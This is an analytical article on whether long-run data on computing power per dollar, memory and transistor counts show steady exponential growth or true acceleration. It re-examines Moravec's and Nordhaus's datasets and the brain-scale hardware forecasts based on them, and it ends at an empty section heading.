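# Do the historical curves of computing power, memory and transistor counts show acceleration or steady exponential growth?

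## Exponential growth, acceleration and the logarithmic axis

Computing hardware has improved by many powers of ten over the past century. The best-known long data series on this improvement track computing power per dollar, memory per dollar and the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a chip. The first two measure price-performance, the amount of computing or memory that a fixed sum buys. Futurists have used charts of all three to argue that technical progress is speeding up, and some have based forecasts of human-level artificial intelligence on them. The values run from small fractions into the billions, so the charts nearly always have a logarithmic axis, or log axis, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100.

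People who study these charts come to opposite conclusions. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) shows transistor counts since 1970 close to a straight line on a log axis, and concludes that the growth rate has been constant, with a doubling about every two years for more than half a century. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2001) plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers on the same kind of axis. The line bent upwards, and he concluded that the growth rate was itself growing. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) had already drawn the same conclusion from a similar chart in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, noting in its caption that exponential growth would appear as a straight line. In *122 Years of Moore's Law*, the investor Steve Jurvetson (2021) extended Kurzweil's chart by two decades and still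 saw an upward bend.

Some of this disagreement comes from the data. Transistors per chip and computing per dollar are different quantities, and a series that begins in 1970 cannot show what happened before then. Some also comes from the word "acceleration", which people use to mean two different things.

### Larger gains and faster growth

Three claims about a growing quantity are easy to confuse. The first is that its absolute gains get larger each year, as when chipmakers add more transistors this year than last. The second is that its growth rate, the proportional increase per year, stays constant, say at 41%. The third is that the growth rate itself rises, say from 41% in one year to 60% in a later one and 100% later still. The doubling time shrinks only if the growth rate rises.

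A constant growth rate produces larger gains each year, since 41% of 1,000 is more than 41% of 100. Yearly gains can also increase while the growth rate falls. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 go up by 3, 5, 7 and 9, but the percentage increase drops from 300% to 56%. Larger yearly gains therefore do not show whether the growth rate rose.

In his essay, Kurzweil says that doubling times shortened from three years to one over the twentieth century, which would mean that the growth rate itself rose. He also illustrates the "accelerating pace" by saying that the first MIPS (million instructions per second) per $1,000 took ninety years to achieve, whereas by 2001 the industry was adding another one every day. Steady exponential growth would also produce this pattern. A quantity that doubles every year grows by one unit a day when it reaches about 530 units, and by ten units a day at about 5,300,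 even though its doubling time stays the same.

This loose use of "exponential" has caused misunderstanding before. Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014), in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, describe an exchange between Kurzweil and Ilkka Tuomi, who disputed that computing trends had been exponential. Kurzweil replied as though Tuomi had called progress linear, which he had not. Muehlhauser and Rieber think Tuomi was using "exponential" strictly and Kurzweil was using it loosely.

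More mathematical definitions can have the same flaw. Orban (2025), in *Jolting Technologies*, defines super-exponential growth by a positive third derivative, meaning that the curve's acceleration is increasing. Every ordinary growing exponential meets this condition, because the third derivative of e^(kt) is k³·e^(kt), which is positive whenever k is. Orban concedes that the condition does not guarantee shrinking doubling times, so it cannot distinguish steady exponential growth from faster-than-exponential growth.

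### The growth forms

Let y be the quantity and t the time in years. Exponential growth has the formula

y(t) = y₀·e^(kt).

Taking natural logarithms gives ln y = ln y₀ + kt, a straight line whose slope k is the continuous growth rate. The doubling time is ln 2/k, or about 0.69/k. A slope of 0.347 per year means a doubling every two years, or growth of 41% a year. Ed Felten notes in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that an economy growing by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, and that a doubling time of 18 months corresponds to growth of about 60% a year.

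Growth whose proportional rate rises is super-exponential, and two versions of it matter for computing. In a double exponential the growth rate itself rises exponentially:

ln y(t) = a + b·e^(ct).

In hyperbolic growth the quantity heads for infinity at a finite date T:

y(t) = C / (T − t)^p.

Different strengths of feedback produce different kinds of growth. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from how the speed of growth, dy/dt, depends on the level already reached, y. If the speed is proportional to the level (dy/dt = ky), growth is exponential. If it is proportional to a higher power of the level (dy/dt = ky^r, with r above 1), growth is hyperbolic. The equation dy/dt = ky·ln y falls in the narrow gap between these cases, and its solution is a double exponential. Ord suggests this could happen if y is the number of researchers and each one's contribution rises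 with the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from one another.

Kurzweil, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), considered all three equations and chose the double exponential because he thought it matched the data and found it hard to imagine infinite knowledge arising from finite matter and energy. The second reason is weaker than it looks because, as Ord points out, hardly anyone who fits a hyperbola expects the real quantity to reach infinity. They expect the formula to fail before T, just as an exponential fails when growth levels off into an S-curve. The formula may still describe a long stretch of history before it fails.

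Felten and Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, also disagree about whether super-exponential growth is common enough to take seriously. Felten writes that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows this way over time. Christiano objected in a comment on Felten's post that almost every measure of human output has done so over the long run, and that population growth rose from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. His example shows that such growth can last a very long time, but not that computing has grown this way too.

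The table shows how each form looks. Its doubling times are based on the growth rate at a given moment, so if that rate is rising, the next doubling arrives a little sooner than the formula gives.

| Form | Doubling time | On a linear axis | On a log axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | ln 2 / k: constant | Flat, then steep | Straight line |
| Double exponential | (ln 2 / bc)·e^(−ct): falls by the same proportion each year and never reaches zero | Flat, then steep | Curve that keeps getting steeper |
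| Hyperbolic | (ln 2 / p)·(T − t): falls by the same amount each year and reaches zero at T | Flat, then vertical at T | Curve that turns vertical at T |

### What each axis reveals and hides

On a linear axis the three forms are hard to tell apart, and all of them seem to have a "knee" where slow growth becomes explosive. For an exponential, the knee is an artefact of where the chart ends. The blog post *Singularity is near* (2005) quotes a comment by Jurvetson that if the same curve is plotted again five years later, the knee will have moved forward five years. Kevin Kelly's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, on The Technium, illustrates this with drawings by Philip Winston. In the first, an exponential seems to go vertical in 30 years' time. When the chart is extended by ten years, that date falls on the flat part of the curve, and the near-vertical part is at the new right-hand edge.

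Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, accepted that an exponential looks the same everywhere along its curve, but argued that its effects differ. Only a few thousand people cared when the early internet grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, but the same three doublings from 10 million to 80 million changed a great deal. This is a fair point about consequences, and it doesn't require the growth rate to rise. Kurzweil also gave a useful rule for these charts, that a straight line may be extended only if time is on a linear axis and the quantity is on a log axis. If time is also on a log axis, a straight line no longer means a constant growth rate.

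Three hypothetical quantities that all start at 1 can illustrate the difference between the axes. The first doubles every two years and the second every year. The third doubles every two years for a decade, then every year.

| Year | Two-year doubling | One-year doubling | Switch at year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5.7 | 32 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 32 | 1,024 | 32 |
| 15 | 181 | 32,768 | 1,024 |
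| 20 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 32,768 |

After twenty years, one of the two steady quantities has grown roughly a thousandfold and the other roughly a millionfold. Neither has accelerated in the strong sense, because each grew at a constant percentage rate. The slower one, starting from 1, grew 41% every year, so its yearly gain rose from 0.41 in the first year to 300 in the last, about 700 times as much.

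On a linear axis that fits its final value, the quantity that switches growth rates is only a thousandth of the way up at year 10. The curve looks flat and then rises steeply, and the change of rate is not visible. On a log axis, the same data form two straight segments, and the acceleration appears as a bend at year 10, where the slope doubles.

A logarithmic chart can look straight, and a straight line can fit it closely, even when the doubling time has halved. Here, a single line fitted to the logarithms of the yearly values accounts for 97% of their variation (an R² of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit). But that line implies a doubling time of 1.33 years, which was not the doubling time in either decade.

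The log axis also obscures absolute increases, because it gives every doubling the same height. The last doubling on a chart adds as much as the quantity had gained in its entire history before then, but takes up no more room than the first. Readers who want to see how many transistors or calculations the world added need the linear axis.

### The doubling-time test

The way to look for acceleration in the strong sense, in any of these datasets, is to split the record into successive periods and compute a doubling time for each. If a quantity goes from y₁ at time t₁ to y₂ at time t₂, then

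doubling time = (t₂ − t₁) / log₂(y₂ / y₁).

The denominator is the number of doublings. For the quantity that switches, the first decade has five doublings, so the doubling time is 10/5, or two years. The second has ten, so it is 10/10, or one year. If the doubling times shrink from period to period, growth was super-exponential over that record. If they hold steady, it was exponential, and if they lengthen, growth slowed, however large the absolute gains. For datasets that list prices, the ratio is inverted, because halving the price doubles price-performance.

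Comparing growth rates in two periods can show that the rate rose, but it can't distinguish a single jump from a double exponential or a hyperbola. Rates also don't always move in one direction. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) summarises one large dataset in which MIPS per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years on average, with a slowdown in the 1970s and 1980s and then a recovery to tenfold every 3.5 years. Someone who compared only the slow period with the fast one would find a striking acceleration.

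The choice of periods is thus a source of bias. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) repeats Jurvetson's warning that one can tell almost any story by selecting segments after the fact, and uses a statistical procedure to place the break instead. An error in a single data point can also distort the result. If a quantity doubles five times in a decade, an error of a factor of two in the last value changes the estimated doubling time from 2 years to either 1.7 or 2.5.

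### Why forecasters care

The distinction matters most when someone extrapolates the curve. Nagy and colleagues found that the curves they fitted were close together over the years with data but diverged wildly beyond them. Suppose the doubling time of some hardware measure was four years half a century ago and is two years now. Forecasters who agree on those doubling times can still predict different waits for a further billionfold improvement, which takes about 30 doublings. The wait is 60 years if the doubling time stays at two years, about 44 years if it keeps falling along a double exponential, and about 35 if it keeps falling along a hyperbola.

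Forecasters of AI have wanted such dates because they think hardware might limit AI progress. Grace (2015) argued in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* that human-level AI is disproportionately likely to arrive when computing on the scale of a human brain becomes affordable, though she noted that people disagree about how much hardware matters. A different slope on the logarithmic axis moves that date a long way, even if the line stays straight. In the Future of Humanity Institute's roadmap for whole brain emulation (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated when $1 million would buy enough computing to simulate a brain. For a model at the level of individual spiking neurons, they got 2019 from supercomputer trends and 2042 from commodity computers. For a more detailed electrical model, the dates were 2033 and 2068. The doubling time was about 1.1 years for supercomputers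 and 1.9 years for commodity computers.

These forecasts depend on the brain's computing needs as well as the growth curve, and both are uncertain. The estimates of the brain's needs that Grace collected run from about 10¹³ to 10²⁵ FLOPS (floating-point operations per second). At her rate of a tenfold improvement every four years, it would take about 48 years to get from the lowest estimate to the highest.

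## Moravec's computing power per $1,000, 1900 to 1998

One of the best-known forecasts of brain-scale hardware is based on a dataset Moravec compiled at Carnegie Mellon University. His chart plots how many MIPS $1,000 would have bought in each of many machines. Kurzweil lists Moravec's data among his sources for *Exponential Growth of Computing*, and the economist William Nordhaus used it as the starting point for *The Progress of Computing* (2002).

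In *Power and Presence* (1998), Moravec described the chart as covering 150 computers from 1900 to 1997. The numerical table with *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* has 134 rows, 133 for machines and one for hand calculation. The machines range from a mechanical calculator of 1891, through punched-card tabulators, relay machines and mainframes, to a Gateway personal computer of 1997. A few entries are odd. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine appears under 1910 with a price of $1 million, although Babbage died without building it, as Nordhaus notes in *Two centuries of productivity growth in computing* (2007). Hand calculation also has a price, $8,500 in 1892.

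For each row of his table, Moravec gives the original price, the price in 1997 dollars, the memory and the speed. ENIAC, the American electronic computer of 1946, cost $600,000, or $4.33 million in 1997 dollars. He rates it at 0.00289 MIPS, or about 0.0000007 MIPS per $1,000. Because the measure is a ratio, the same chart can include a $10 million Cray supercomputer and a $1,300 Apple II. The inflation adjustment accounts for about four of the roughly 41 doublings since 1900.

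The data are densest in the most recent years, with a third of all the rows falling in the eight years from 1987 to 1994. Moravec credits the data for those years to Richard Wallace's 1994 computer architecture class at New York University, and to four of its students in particular.

### Rating machines that ran no instructions

A desk calculator of 1911 executed no instructions, so it has no MIPS figure in the ordinary sense. Moravec's solution goes back to his essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), where he measured computing by how unpredictably a device changes state. A stationary rock does almost no computing by this standard, because anyone can predict what it will do next. If a machine can move to any of N equally likely next states in time t, its computing power is

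log₂(N) / t,

in bits per second. His example was the PDP-10, then the standard computer in AI laboratories. In one microsecond it could execute one of 2⁵ instructions, using one of 2⁴ registers and one of 2¹⁸ memory locations. That makes 27 bits per microsecond, or 27 million bits per second. Moravec lowered the figure to 8.5 million, mainly because different sequences of instructions can lead to the same result.

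To compare machines across the century he used a simpler formula, which Nordhaus sets out:

rating = c × [6 + log₂(memory) + word length] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8].

The numerator is the information in one operation, and the denominator is the average time an operation takes, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. The constant c scales the result so that the VAX-11/780, a 1977 minicomputer, scores exactly 1 MIPS. The formula uses only a few facts about a machine, which historians can recover for nearly every computer since 1940 and for some earlier calculators.

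For recent machines, Moravec switched to benchmarks, which are standard test programs. In the *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), he counted one point on the SPEC92 benchmark as 1 MIPS and one point on its successor, SPEC95, as 40 MIPS. He said the benchmarks usually agreed to within a factor of two. Anders Sandberg objected in the same exchange that MIPS ratings depend heavily on the benchmark and the processor design, though he thought they were adequate for order-of-magnitude estimates.

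A twofold error in a machine's rating hardly matters over the whole chart, where the values span almost 13 orders of magnitude, but it matters a lot over a few years. The best machine of 1997 gave 34 times as much computing per dollar as the best of 1990, which implies a doubling time of 1.4 years. If one of those two ratings is off by up to a factor of two, the true doubling time could be between 1.15 and 1.7 years.

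### Moravec's case for acceleration

Moravec gave some of his results as total gains and others as doubling times. It is easy to convert between the two, because a thousandfold gain is almost exactly ten doublings and a millionfold gain is almost exactly twenty.

| Period | Moravec's figure | Doubling time | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–1940 | Thousandfold gain | 4 years | 19% a year |
| 1940–1980 | Millionfold gain | 2 years | 41% a year |
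| 1980s | Doubling every 18 months | 1.5 years | 59% a year |
| 1990s | Doubling every 12 months | 1 year | 100% a year |

Moravec was claiming acceleration in the strong sense, and his evidence was the upward bend on the log axis. A linear axis would have hidden the bend. On a linear chart tall enough to include the 1997 Gateway, the best machine of 1990 would be 3% of the way up, and everything before 1980 would lie along the bottom.

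Moravec's figures fit a double exponential better than a hyperbola. In a hyperbola, the doubling time falls in a straight line, so a fall from four years around 1920 to two years around 1960 would have brought it to zero in 2000, but Moravec put it at a year in the late 1990s. In a double exponential, the doubling time halves at regular intervals. Halving every 40 years gives 1.3 years for the mid-1980s and 1.1 for the mid-1990s, which is much closer to his figures. Sandberg tried fitting a hyperbola to the data itself and reported that the data seemed to be "just superexponential", though he gave no details of the fit.

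Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, also offered an explanation. In the 1980s microcomputers created a consumer market and competition grew. Engineers began designing computers on cheap workstations, which automated more and more of the work, and the time to bring out a new generation fell from two years to under nine months. Such feedback could make growth super-exponential. But shorter product cycles raise the growth rate only if each generation still improves by as much as before, and Moravec gives no figures for the improvement per generation.

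Moravec had earlier described steady growth. In the 1978 essay he called the fall in transistor prices "remarkably stable", at a factor of ten every five years. In *The Universal Robot* (1991) he wrote that machine calculation had improved a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century, which is a constant doubling time of two years. He recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that he changed his mind after adding the data from the 1990s. The case for continuing acceleration therefore depends heavily on the newest data points.

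### What the numerical table shows

The simplest way to check Moravec's doubling times with the table is to take the machine with the most MIPS per $1,000 (in 1997 dollars) in each era and calculate the doubling time from each machine to the next.

| Period | Best machine at start and end | Gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–1939 | Steiger Millionaire, Zuse-2 | 53-fold | 6.8 years |
| 1939–1949 | Zuse-2, EDSAC | 1,190-fold | 1.0 years |
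| 1949–1960 | EDSAC, DEC PDP-1 | 39-fold | 2.1 years |
| 1960–1969 | DEC PDP-1, Data General Nova | 21-fold | 2.1 years |
| 1969–1980 | Data General Nova, TRS-80 Model 3 | 5.5-fold | 4.5 years |
| 1980–1990 | TRS-80 Model 3, Dell 320LX | 175-fold | 1.3 years |
| 1990–1997 | Dell 320LX, Gateway G6-200 | 34-fold | 1.4 years |

Progress before the war was even slower than Moravec's summary suggests. The best machine of 1939 gave about 50 times as much computing per dollar as the best of 1900, not 1,000 times as much. Moravec's caption describes the thousandfold gain as an increase in speed over manual methods, but the fastest pre-war machine in the table is only about 170 times as fast as hand calculation. Hand calculation also gave more computing per dollar than any machine before 1919.

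These early figures are uncertain. Only 13 rows date from before 1940, including the hand calculator and the unbuilt Analytical Engine. Nordhaus found that Moravec had documented little of his data and that some of it was inaccurate, so he began checking it against original sources. He also found that estimates of early machines' performance could differ by a factor of three. An error of that size in either the 1900 or the 1939 machine would put the pre-war doubling time between 5.3 and 9.4 years. Even 5.3 years is more than twice the post-war doubling time, so an error of this size would not eliminate the speed-up around 1940.

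The table gives much less support for acceleration after that. The fastest decade was the 1940s, when electronic machines replaced relays and computing per dollar doubled every year. The doubling time then lengthened to two years, whereas a smooth double exponential would have kept shortening it. The best machines also don't show the drop in doubling time from 18 months in the 1980s to 12 months in the 1990s, since they doubled about every 16 months in both periods.

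But the table above depends on where the periods begin and end. In 1982 Commodore brought out the Commodore 64, a $500 home computer with 13 times as much computing per dollar as the best machine of 1980. Moving one boundary from 1980 to 1982 changes the story:

| Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 1949–1960 | 2.1 years |
| 1960–1969 | 2.1 years |
| 1969–1982 | 2.1 years |
| 1982–1990 | 2.2 years |
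| 1990–1997 | 1.4 years |

With this boundary, growth was steady for four decades and sped up only in the 1990s, whereas with the earlier boundary it slowed sharply in the 1970s and sped up around 1980. Both tables come from the same data and show faster growth at the end, but they differ in when the speedup started and what came before it.

Over shorter periods, the doubling time depends even more on which years are chosen. For the best machines, computing power per $1,000 doubled every 12 months from 1993 to 1996, as Moravec said, but only every 2.6 years from 1991 to 1993. The median machine may be a better guide, since it doesn't depend on one outstanding product. The table has ten machines from 1990 and eleven from 1994, and the median rose from 3.1 to 15.6 MIPS per $1,000, a doubling every 1.7 years.

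Before the 1990s, all these comparisons depend heavily on which machines are chosen, because computing per dollar varied widely. The IBM 1620 and the DEC PDP-1 both date from 1960 and cost $200,000 and $150,000, but the PDP-1 gave 160 times as much computing per dollar, a difference equal to about 15 years of progress at a two-year doubling time. By 1996 the best and worst machines differed only by a factor of two. Moravec attributed the narrowing to competition, which drove weak products off the market faster. The choice of machines must also have contributed, because every computer in the table from 1991 on cost less than $10,000, whereas earlier rows mix home computers with mainframes and supercomputers. Cheap mass-market machines tended to offer more MIPS per dollar, so a curve fitted to all the rows would partly reflect this change in the sample rather than technical progress.

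The data cover 17 years of the final acceleration if it began around 1980, and seven if it began around 1990. That is too short a period to show whether the acceleration was the start of a lasting rise in the growth rate or a temporary burst like the one in the 1940s.

### Brain-scale hardware in the 2020s

Moravec's forecast needed a target as well as a trend. He took the target from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because it does work that robot-vision programs also do. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, reasons as follows:

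1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points in the image, about ten times a second.
2. An efficient vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or a billion instructions per second, which is 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 million MIPS.

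The last step is the weakest, because it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. Sandberg argued that the retina is unusually optimised and may not be representative. From a rough count of signals between groups of neurons in the cortex, he estimated 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's estimate. Moravec agreed that the retina was untypical but said he had no better comparison, and that using it could make his estimate too high or too low.

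He also cited Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its chess chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov used his brain at one-thirtieth efficiency when playing chess. The comparison adds little, since Moravec had no independent evidence for that efficiency.

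Moravec chose a price of $1,000 because he thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people. He predicted that suitable computers would reach that price in the 2020s "at the present rate". Grace thought someone would build a humanlike machine as soon as the hardware cost $1 million, which would bring the date forward by more than a decade.

The Gateway of 1997 gave 119 MIPS per $1,000, so 100 million MIPS was almost 20 doublings away. The date then follows from the doubling time:

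| Doubling time after 1997 | $1,000 buys 100 million MIPS in about |
|---|---|
| 1 year, halving every 40 years | 2014 |
| 1 year, constant | 2017 |
| 1.4 years, constant (best machines, 1990–1997) | 2024 |
| 1.5 years, constant | 2026 |
| 2 years, constant | 2036 |

Moravec's date in the 2020s assumes steady exponential growth, with a constant doubling time of between about 14 and 20 months, even though he drew it from a chart that he labelled faster than exponential. Further acceleration would have brought the date forward, and so would the one-year doubling time that he gave for the late 1990s. He did allow for further acceleration, writing that the graph hinted at still shorter doubling times. But he left it out of a simple model he built for the economist Robin Hanson, who had questioned whether AI progress depended on computing power. In that model, the cost of computing halved every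 year, and a 100-MIPS computer reached 100 million MIPS in year 20.

The recent acceleration still mattered to the forecast, because it set the "present rate". In the mid-1980s Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take 10 million MIPS, and he expected a $10,000 computer to reach that by about 2020 or 2030. By 1998 he had raised the estimate tenfold and cut the price tenfold, so the target required a hundred times more computing power per dollar. Moravec recalls that the date stayed at about 2030 because data from the 1990s showed costs falling faster. With the two-year doubling time of his 1991 essay, the new target would have delayed the date by 13 years.

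In an earlier forecast, Moravec overestimated progress by extrapolating a burst of fast growth. In 1978 he expected the boom in microprocessors to cut the cost of computing a hundredfold in five years, and then tenfold in the next five. In his later table, the best machines improved by a factor of about 80 over the decade, rather than the thousandfold he had predicted.

Ten years after the *Robot* forecast, Moravec was using a slower growth rate. In *Rise of the Robots* (Scientific American, 2008), he repeated that computing power per dollar had doubled every year in the 1990s and noted that a $1,099 laptop reached about 10,000 MIPS. That left a gap of a factor of 10,000, or just over 13 doublings, which he expected to take 20 or 30 years to close. This implies a doubling time of 18 to 27 months.

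## Nordhaus's recalculation: one break or continuous speeding up

Nordhaus started with Moravec's data and built a larger dataset of his own. His draft of July 2001 covered 107 devices, the draft of March 2002 covered 187, and the published paper, *Two centuries of productivity growth in computing*, covered 253. All three versions show slow progress before the Second World War and very fast progress after it. They give different growth rates for particular decades, which matter for deciding whether growth jumped once or kept speeding up.

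### How Nordhaus measured the cost of computing

In the March 2002 draft, Nordhaus compared rating a computer by its raw MIPS to rating an engine by its revolutions per minute. An instruction may move a short number or divide a long one, and MIPS counts both as one. He replaced instructions with standardised operations, and defined one unit of computing power as the ability to add twenty 32-bit numbers, each about nine digits long, in a second. In the 2007 paper, one unit is the computing power of a person with pencil and paper who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds.

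No single test suits both a clerk and a personal computer, so Nordhaus linked several. He used addition speed for the oldest devices, then Moravec's formula and a similar one that Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation published in 1966, and finally modern benchmarks. Errors could build up across the links, so his colleague Ray Fair checked the result by timing a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell computer. The Dell was 470 billion times as powerful as manual calculation by this direct test and 410 billion times by Nordhaus's index. The two figures agree very closely for such a large range, at least for arithmetic.

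Moravec had divided speed by purchase price. Nordhaus instead estimated what it cost to run each machine, including interest, depreciation and operating costs such as staff. He then adjusted this cost for inflation and, separately, compared it with wages.

Including operating costs can reverse the ranking of two machines. In Moravec's table, the Data General Nova, a $7,600 minicomputer, was the best machine of 1969. In the appendix to Nordhaus's 2002 draft, an operation on the Nova costs almost three times as much as one on the CDC 6600, a $7.5 million supercomputer from 1964.

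### A break in the 1940s

In the 2007 paper, Nordhaus estimated that computing had improved between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times since manual computing, depending on the measure. His detailed results for 1850 to 2006 show gains of about 2 trillion times in speed, 7 trillion times in computing per constant dollar and 73 trillion times in computing per hour's wages. These gains equal about 41, 43 and 46 doublings, respectively.

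Very little of this improvement came before the war. The median device of 1900–1939 did a calculation for about a fifth of what it cost by hand, a gain of little more than two doublings. Nordhaus estimated that the cost fell by 0.6% a year before 1945, with a standard error of 1 percentage point, so the true trend could have been zero.

In the 2002 draft, computing per dollar falls by 1.5% a year from 1850 to 1940. Some of that decline probably comes from mixing two sets of ratings. Nordhaus and his research assistant Eric Weese recalculated the power of some early machines from historical sources, but kept Moravec's figures for others. As a result, a tabulator from 1902 has 40 times the rating of an IBM tabulator from 1919. For the 2007 paper they gathered performance data on 32 technologies from before 1940, but Nordhaus considered the price and performance data reasonably reliable for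 only 12.

Nordhaus's drafts placed the break at 1940. In the paper, he used a Chow test, which checks whether separate trends before and after a given date fit better than a single trend. The best-fitting date was 1944, though neighbouring years fitted almost as well. The test rules out a single constant growth rate from 1850 to 2006 but not smooth acceleration, because two lines would also fit a smoothly bending curve better than one. Nagy and colleagues later directly compared a single break with smooth acceleration.

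### Growth rates by decade

Nordhaus's published estimate of average post-war growth is slightly faster than the estimates in his drafts, although the percentage he gives is lower. The abstract of the September 2001 version, like the July draft, gives a growth rate of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001, a doubling every 1.6 years. The 2002 draft gives "close to 50 percent", or a doubling about every 1.7 years. The 2007 paper gives 45% a year since 1945, but this is a continuous growth rate, equivalent to 57% a year compounded annually and a doubling every 1.5 years.

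The rates for each decade need the same conversion. Nordhaus's July 2001 draft lists them as 50%, 41%, 17%, 23%, 59% and 58%, without stating whether they are continuous or ordinary annual rates. They are probably continuous, because a continuous rate of 58% or 59% equals ordinary growth of about 80% a year. AI Impacts reports growth of around 80% a year after 1980, citing a 2001 version of the paper. The table therefore treats the listed rates as continuous.

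| Decade | Growth rate, July 2001 | Doubling time, July 2001 | Growth rate, March 2002 | Doubling time, March 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s | 65% | 1.4 years | 67% | 1.4 years |
| 1950s | 51% | 1.7 years | 59% | 1.5 years |
| 1960s | 19% | 4.1 years | 30% | 2.6 years |
| 1970s | 26% | 3.0 years | 29% | 2.7 years |
| 1980s | 80% | 1.2 years | 70% | 1.3 years |
| 1990–2001 | 79% | 1.2 years | 80% | 1.2 years |

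In both drafts growth was fast in the 1940s, slowed for two decades and recovered in the 1980s. The extra 80 machines in the second draft shortened the doubling time for the 1960s from about four years to under three, so estimates for a single decade are fragile. For the 2007 paper, Nordhaus used decades that begin in years ending in 5:

| Period | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 57% | 1.5 years |
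| 1955–1965 | 53% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 44% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 24% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 110% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 84% | 1.1 years |

The slowdown now falls mainly between 1975 and 1985. Nordhaus wrote that he could not resolve its timing or cause. He called the accelerations in 1945 and 1985 highly significant. The slowdown is less certain, because the change in trend at 1975 is just under twice its standard error.

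Median costs fell more slowly from the 1960s to the 1980s and then much faster, whether measured against prices or wages.

### Is the slowdown real?

Some of the slowdown may come from how Nordhaus rated the machines. In the 2002 draft, he meant his units to match the MIPS scale, on which the VAX-11/780 scores 1. But the appendix gives that machine 6.38 units, because he rated many computers made before 1980 by averaging Moravec's and Knight's formulas. Two closely related IBM mainframes show a similar gap. The 370/168 has 8.9 units under Moravec's original rating, and the 370/168-3, dated a year later, has 38.9 under the averaged formulas.

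Nordhaus switched to other ratings from about 1980. If the formulas overrated most earlier machines, the switch would make progress around 1980 look slower than it was. A sixfold error equals 2.7 doublings, and there were fewer than four doublings in the whole of the 1970s at the draft's growth rate.

The rating of a single computer, the Commodore 64, could make the 1970s slowdown disappear from Moravec's data. Nordhaus used a different rating from John McCallum, who compiles price and performance data on computer hardware. With McCallum's rating, the Commodore 64's advantage over the best machine of 1980 fell from 13 times to about 1.2 times on capital cost alone, and it was worse than the 1980 machine once operating costs were added.

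The mix of machines in the 2007 paper also shifted from mainframes and minicomputers towards small personal computers. As a result, its median computer of the 1980s had half as much fast memory as its median computer of the 1970s.

The speed of the later recovery also depends on the measure. For 1992 to 2002, Nordhaus found growth of 86% a year on his own index (a doubling time of 1.1 years) and 68% on WorldBench, a test based on ordinary office and home software (1.3 years). The US government's price index for personal computers implies a doubling time of 2.4 years for 1990–2004. Nordhaus attributed such gaps to the official method, which prices components rather than performance, and to the growing share of a computer's price that pays for things other than computing.

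Even the slower WorldBench figure exceeds the average growth rate since 1945, so the recovery is better established than the depth of the slump before it.

### One jump can look like steady acceleration

A single break is enough to bend a long chart upwards on a log axis. Suppose computing per dollar stayed flat until 1944 and then doubled every 1.6 years, with no later change. Someone who measured it over 40-year periods would find:

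| Period | Average doubling time |
|---|---|
| 1900–1940 | No growth |
| 1920–1960 | 4 years |
| 1940–1980 | 1.8 years |
| 1960–2000 | 1.6 years |

The growth rate changed only once, but averaging over long periods makes the doubling time seem to shrink steadily. The second period contains 24 flat years and 16 fast ones, so its average doubling time of four years describes neither part. A smooth curve fitted to the whole century would also spread the jump in growth rate over several decades.

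After 1945, Nordhaus's data fit neither a constant exponential nor steady acceleration. Growth rates fell for three decades, then rose above their earlier level. Nordhaus also compared two longer periods and found that computing per dollar doubled about every 1.9 years from 1945 to 1980 and every 1.1 years after that. This is acceleration in the strong sense, but it came as a second step up in the growth rate, after a slowdown.

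Part of the second step looks like catching up with the earlier trend. If computing per dollar had kept growing at its 1945–1955 rate, it would have been about 33 times as high in 1985 as Nordhaus's regression implies. By 1995 the gap was less than a factor of two, and by 2006 the actual series was about three times as high as the old trend. That extra progress amounts to fewer than two doublings out of some 41 over 61 years. A straight line on a log axis therefore fits the endpoints fairly well but misses the middle by a wide margin.

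Moravec's table ends in 1997, so later machines provide a small test of whether growth continued to speed up. The 2002 draft includes five of them, all made by Dell. From the 1997 Gateway to the last Dell, from 2002, the total cost of an operation halved every 1.4 years, and the capital cost alone halved every 1.1 years. Neither rate is faster than the one-year doubling Moravec reported for the 1990s. The larger 2007 dataset also shows no further acceleration after 1995. Growth appears to slow, but the slowing is within the margin of error.

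Nordhaus nevertheless used the recent fast rate for a forecast in the 2002 draft. He estimated that the brain had about a million times the capacity of the best personal computers, a gap of 20 doublings. Assuming growth of 80% a year, he expected a machine with the brain's capacity to cost around $2,000 by 2025. At the average rate since 1940, 49% a year, the 20 doublings would have taken until about 2037. He left the forecast out of the published paper, where he said only that computers were approaching the capacity of the brain.

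### Sandberg and Bostrom's fits

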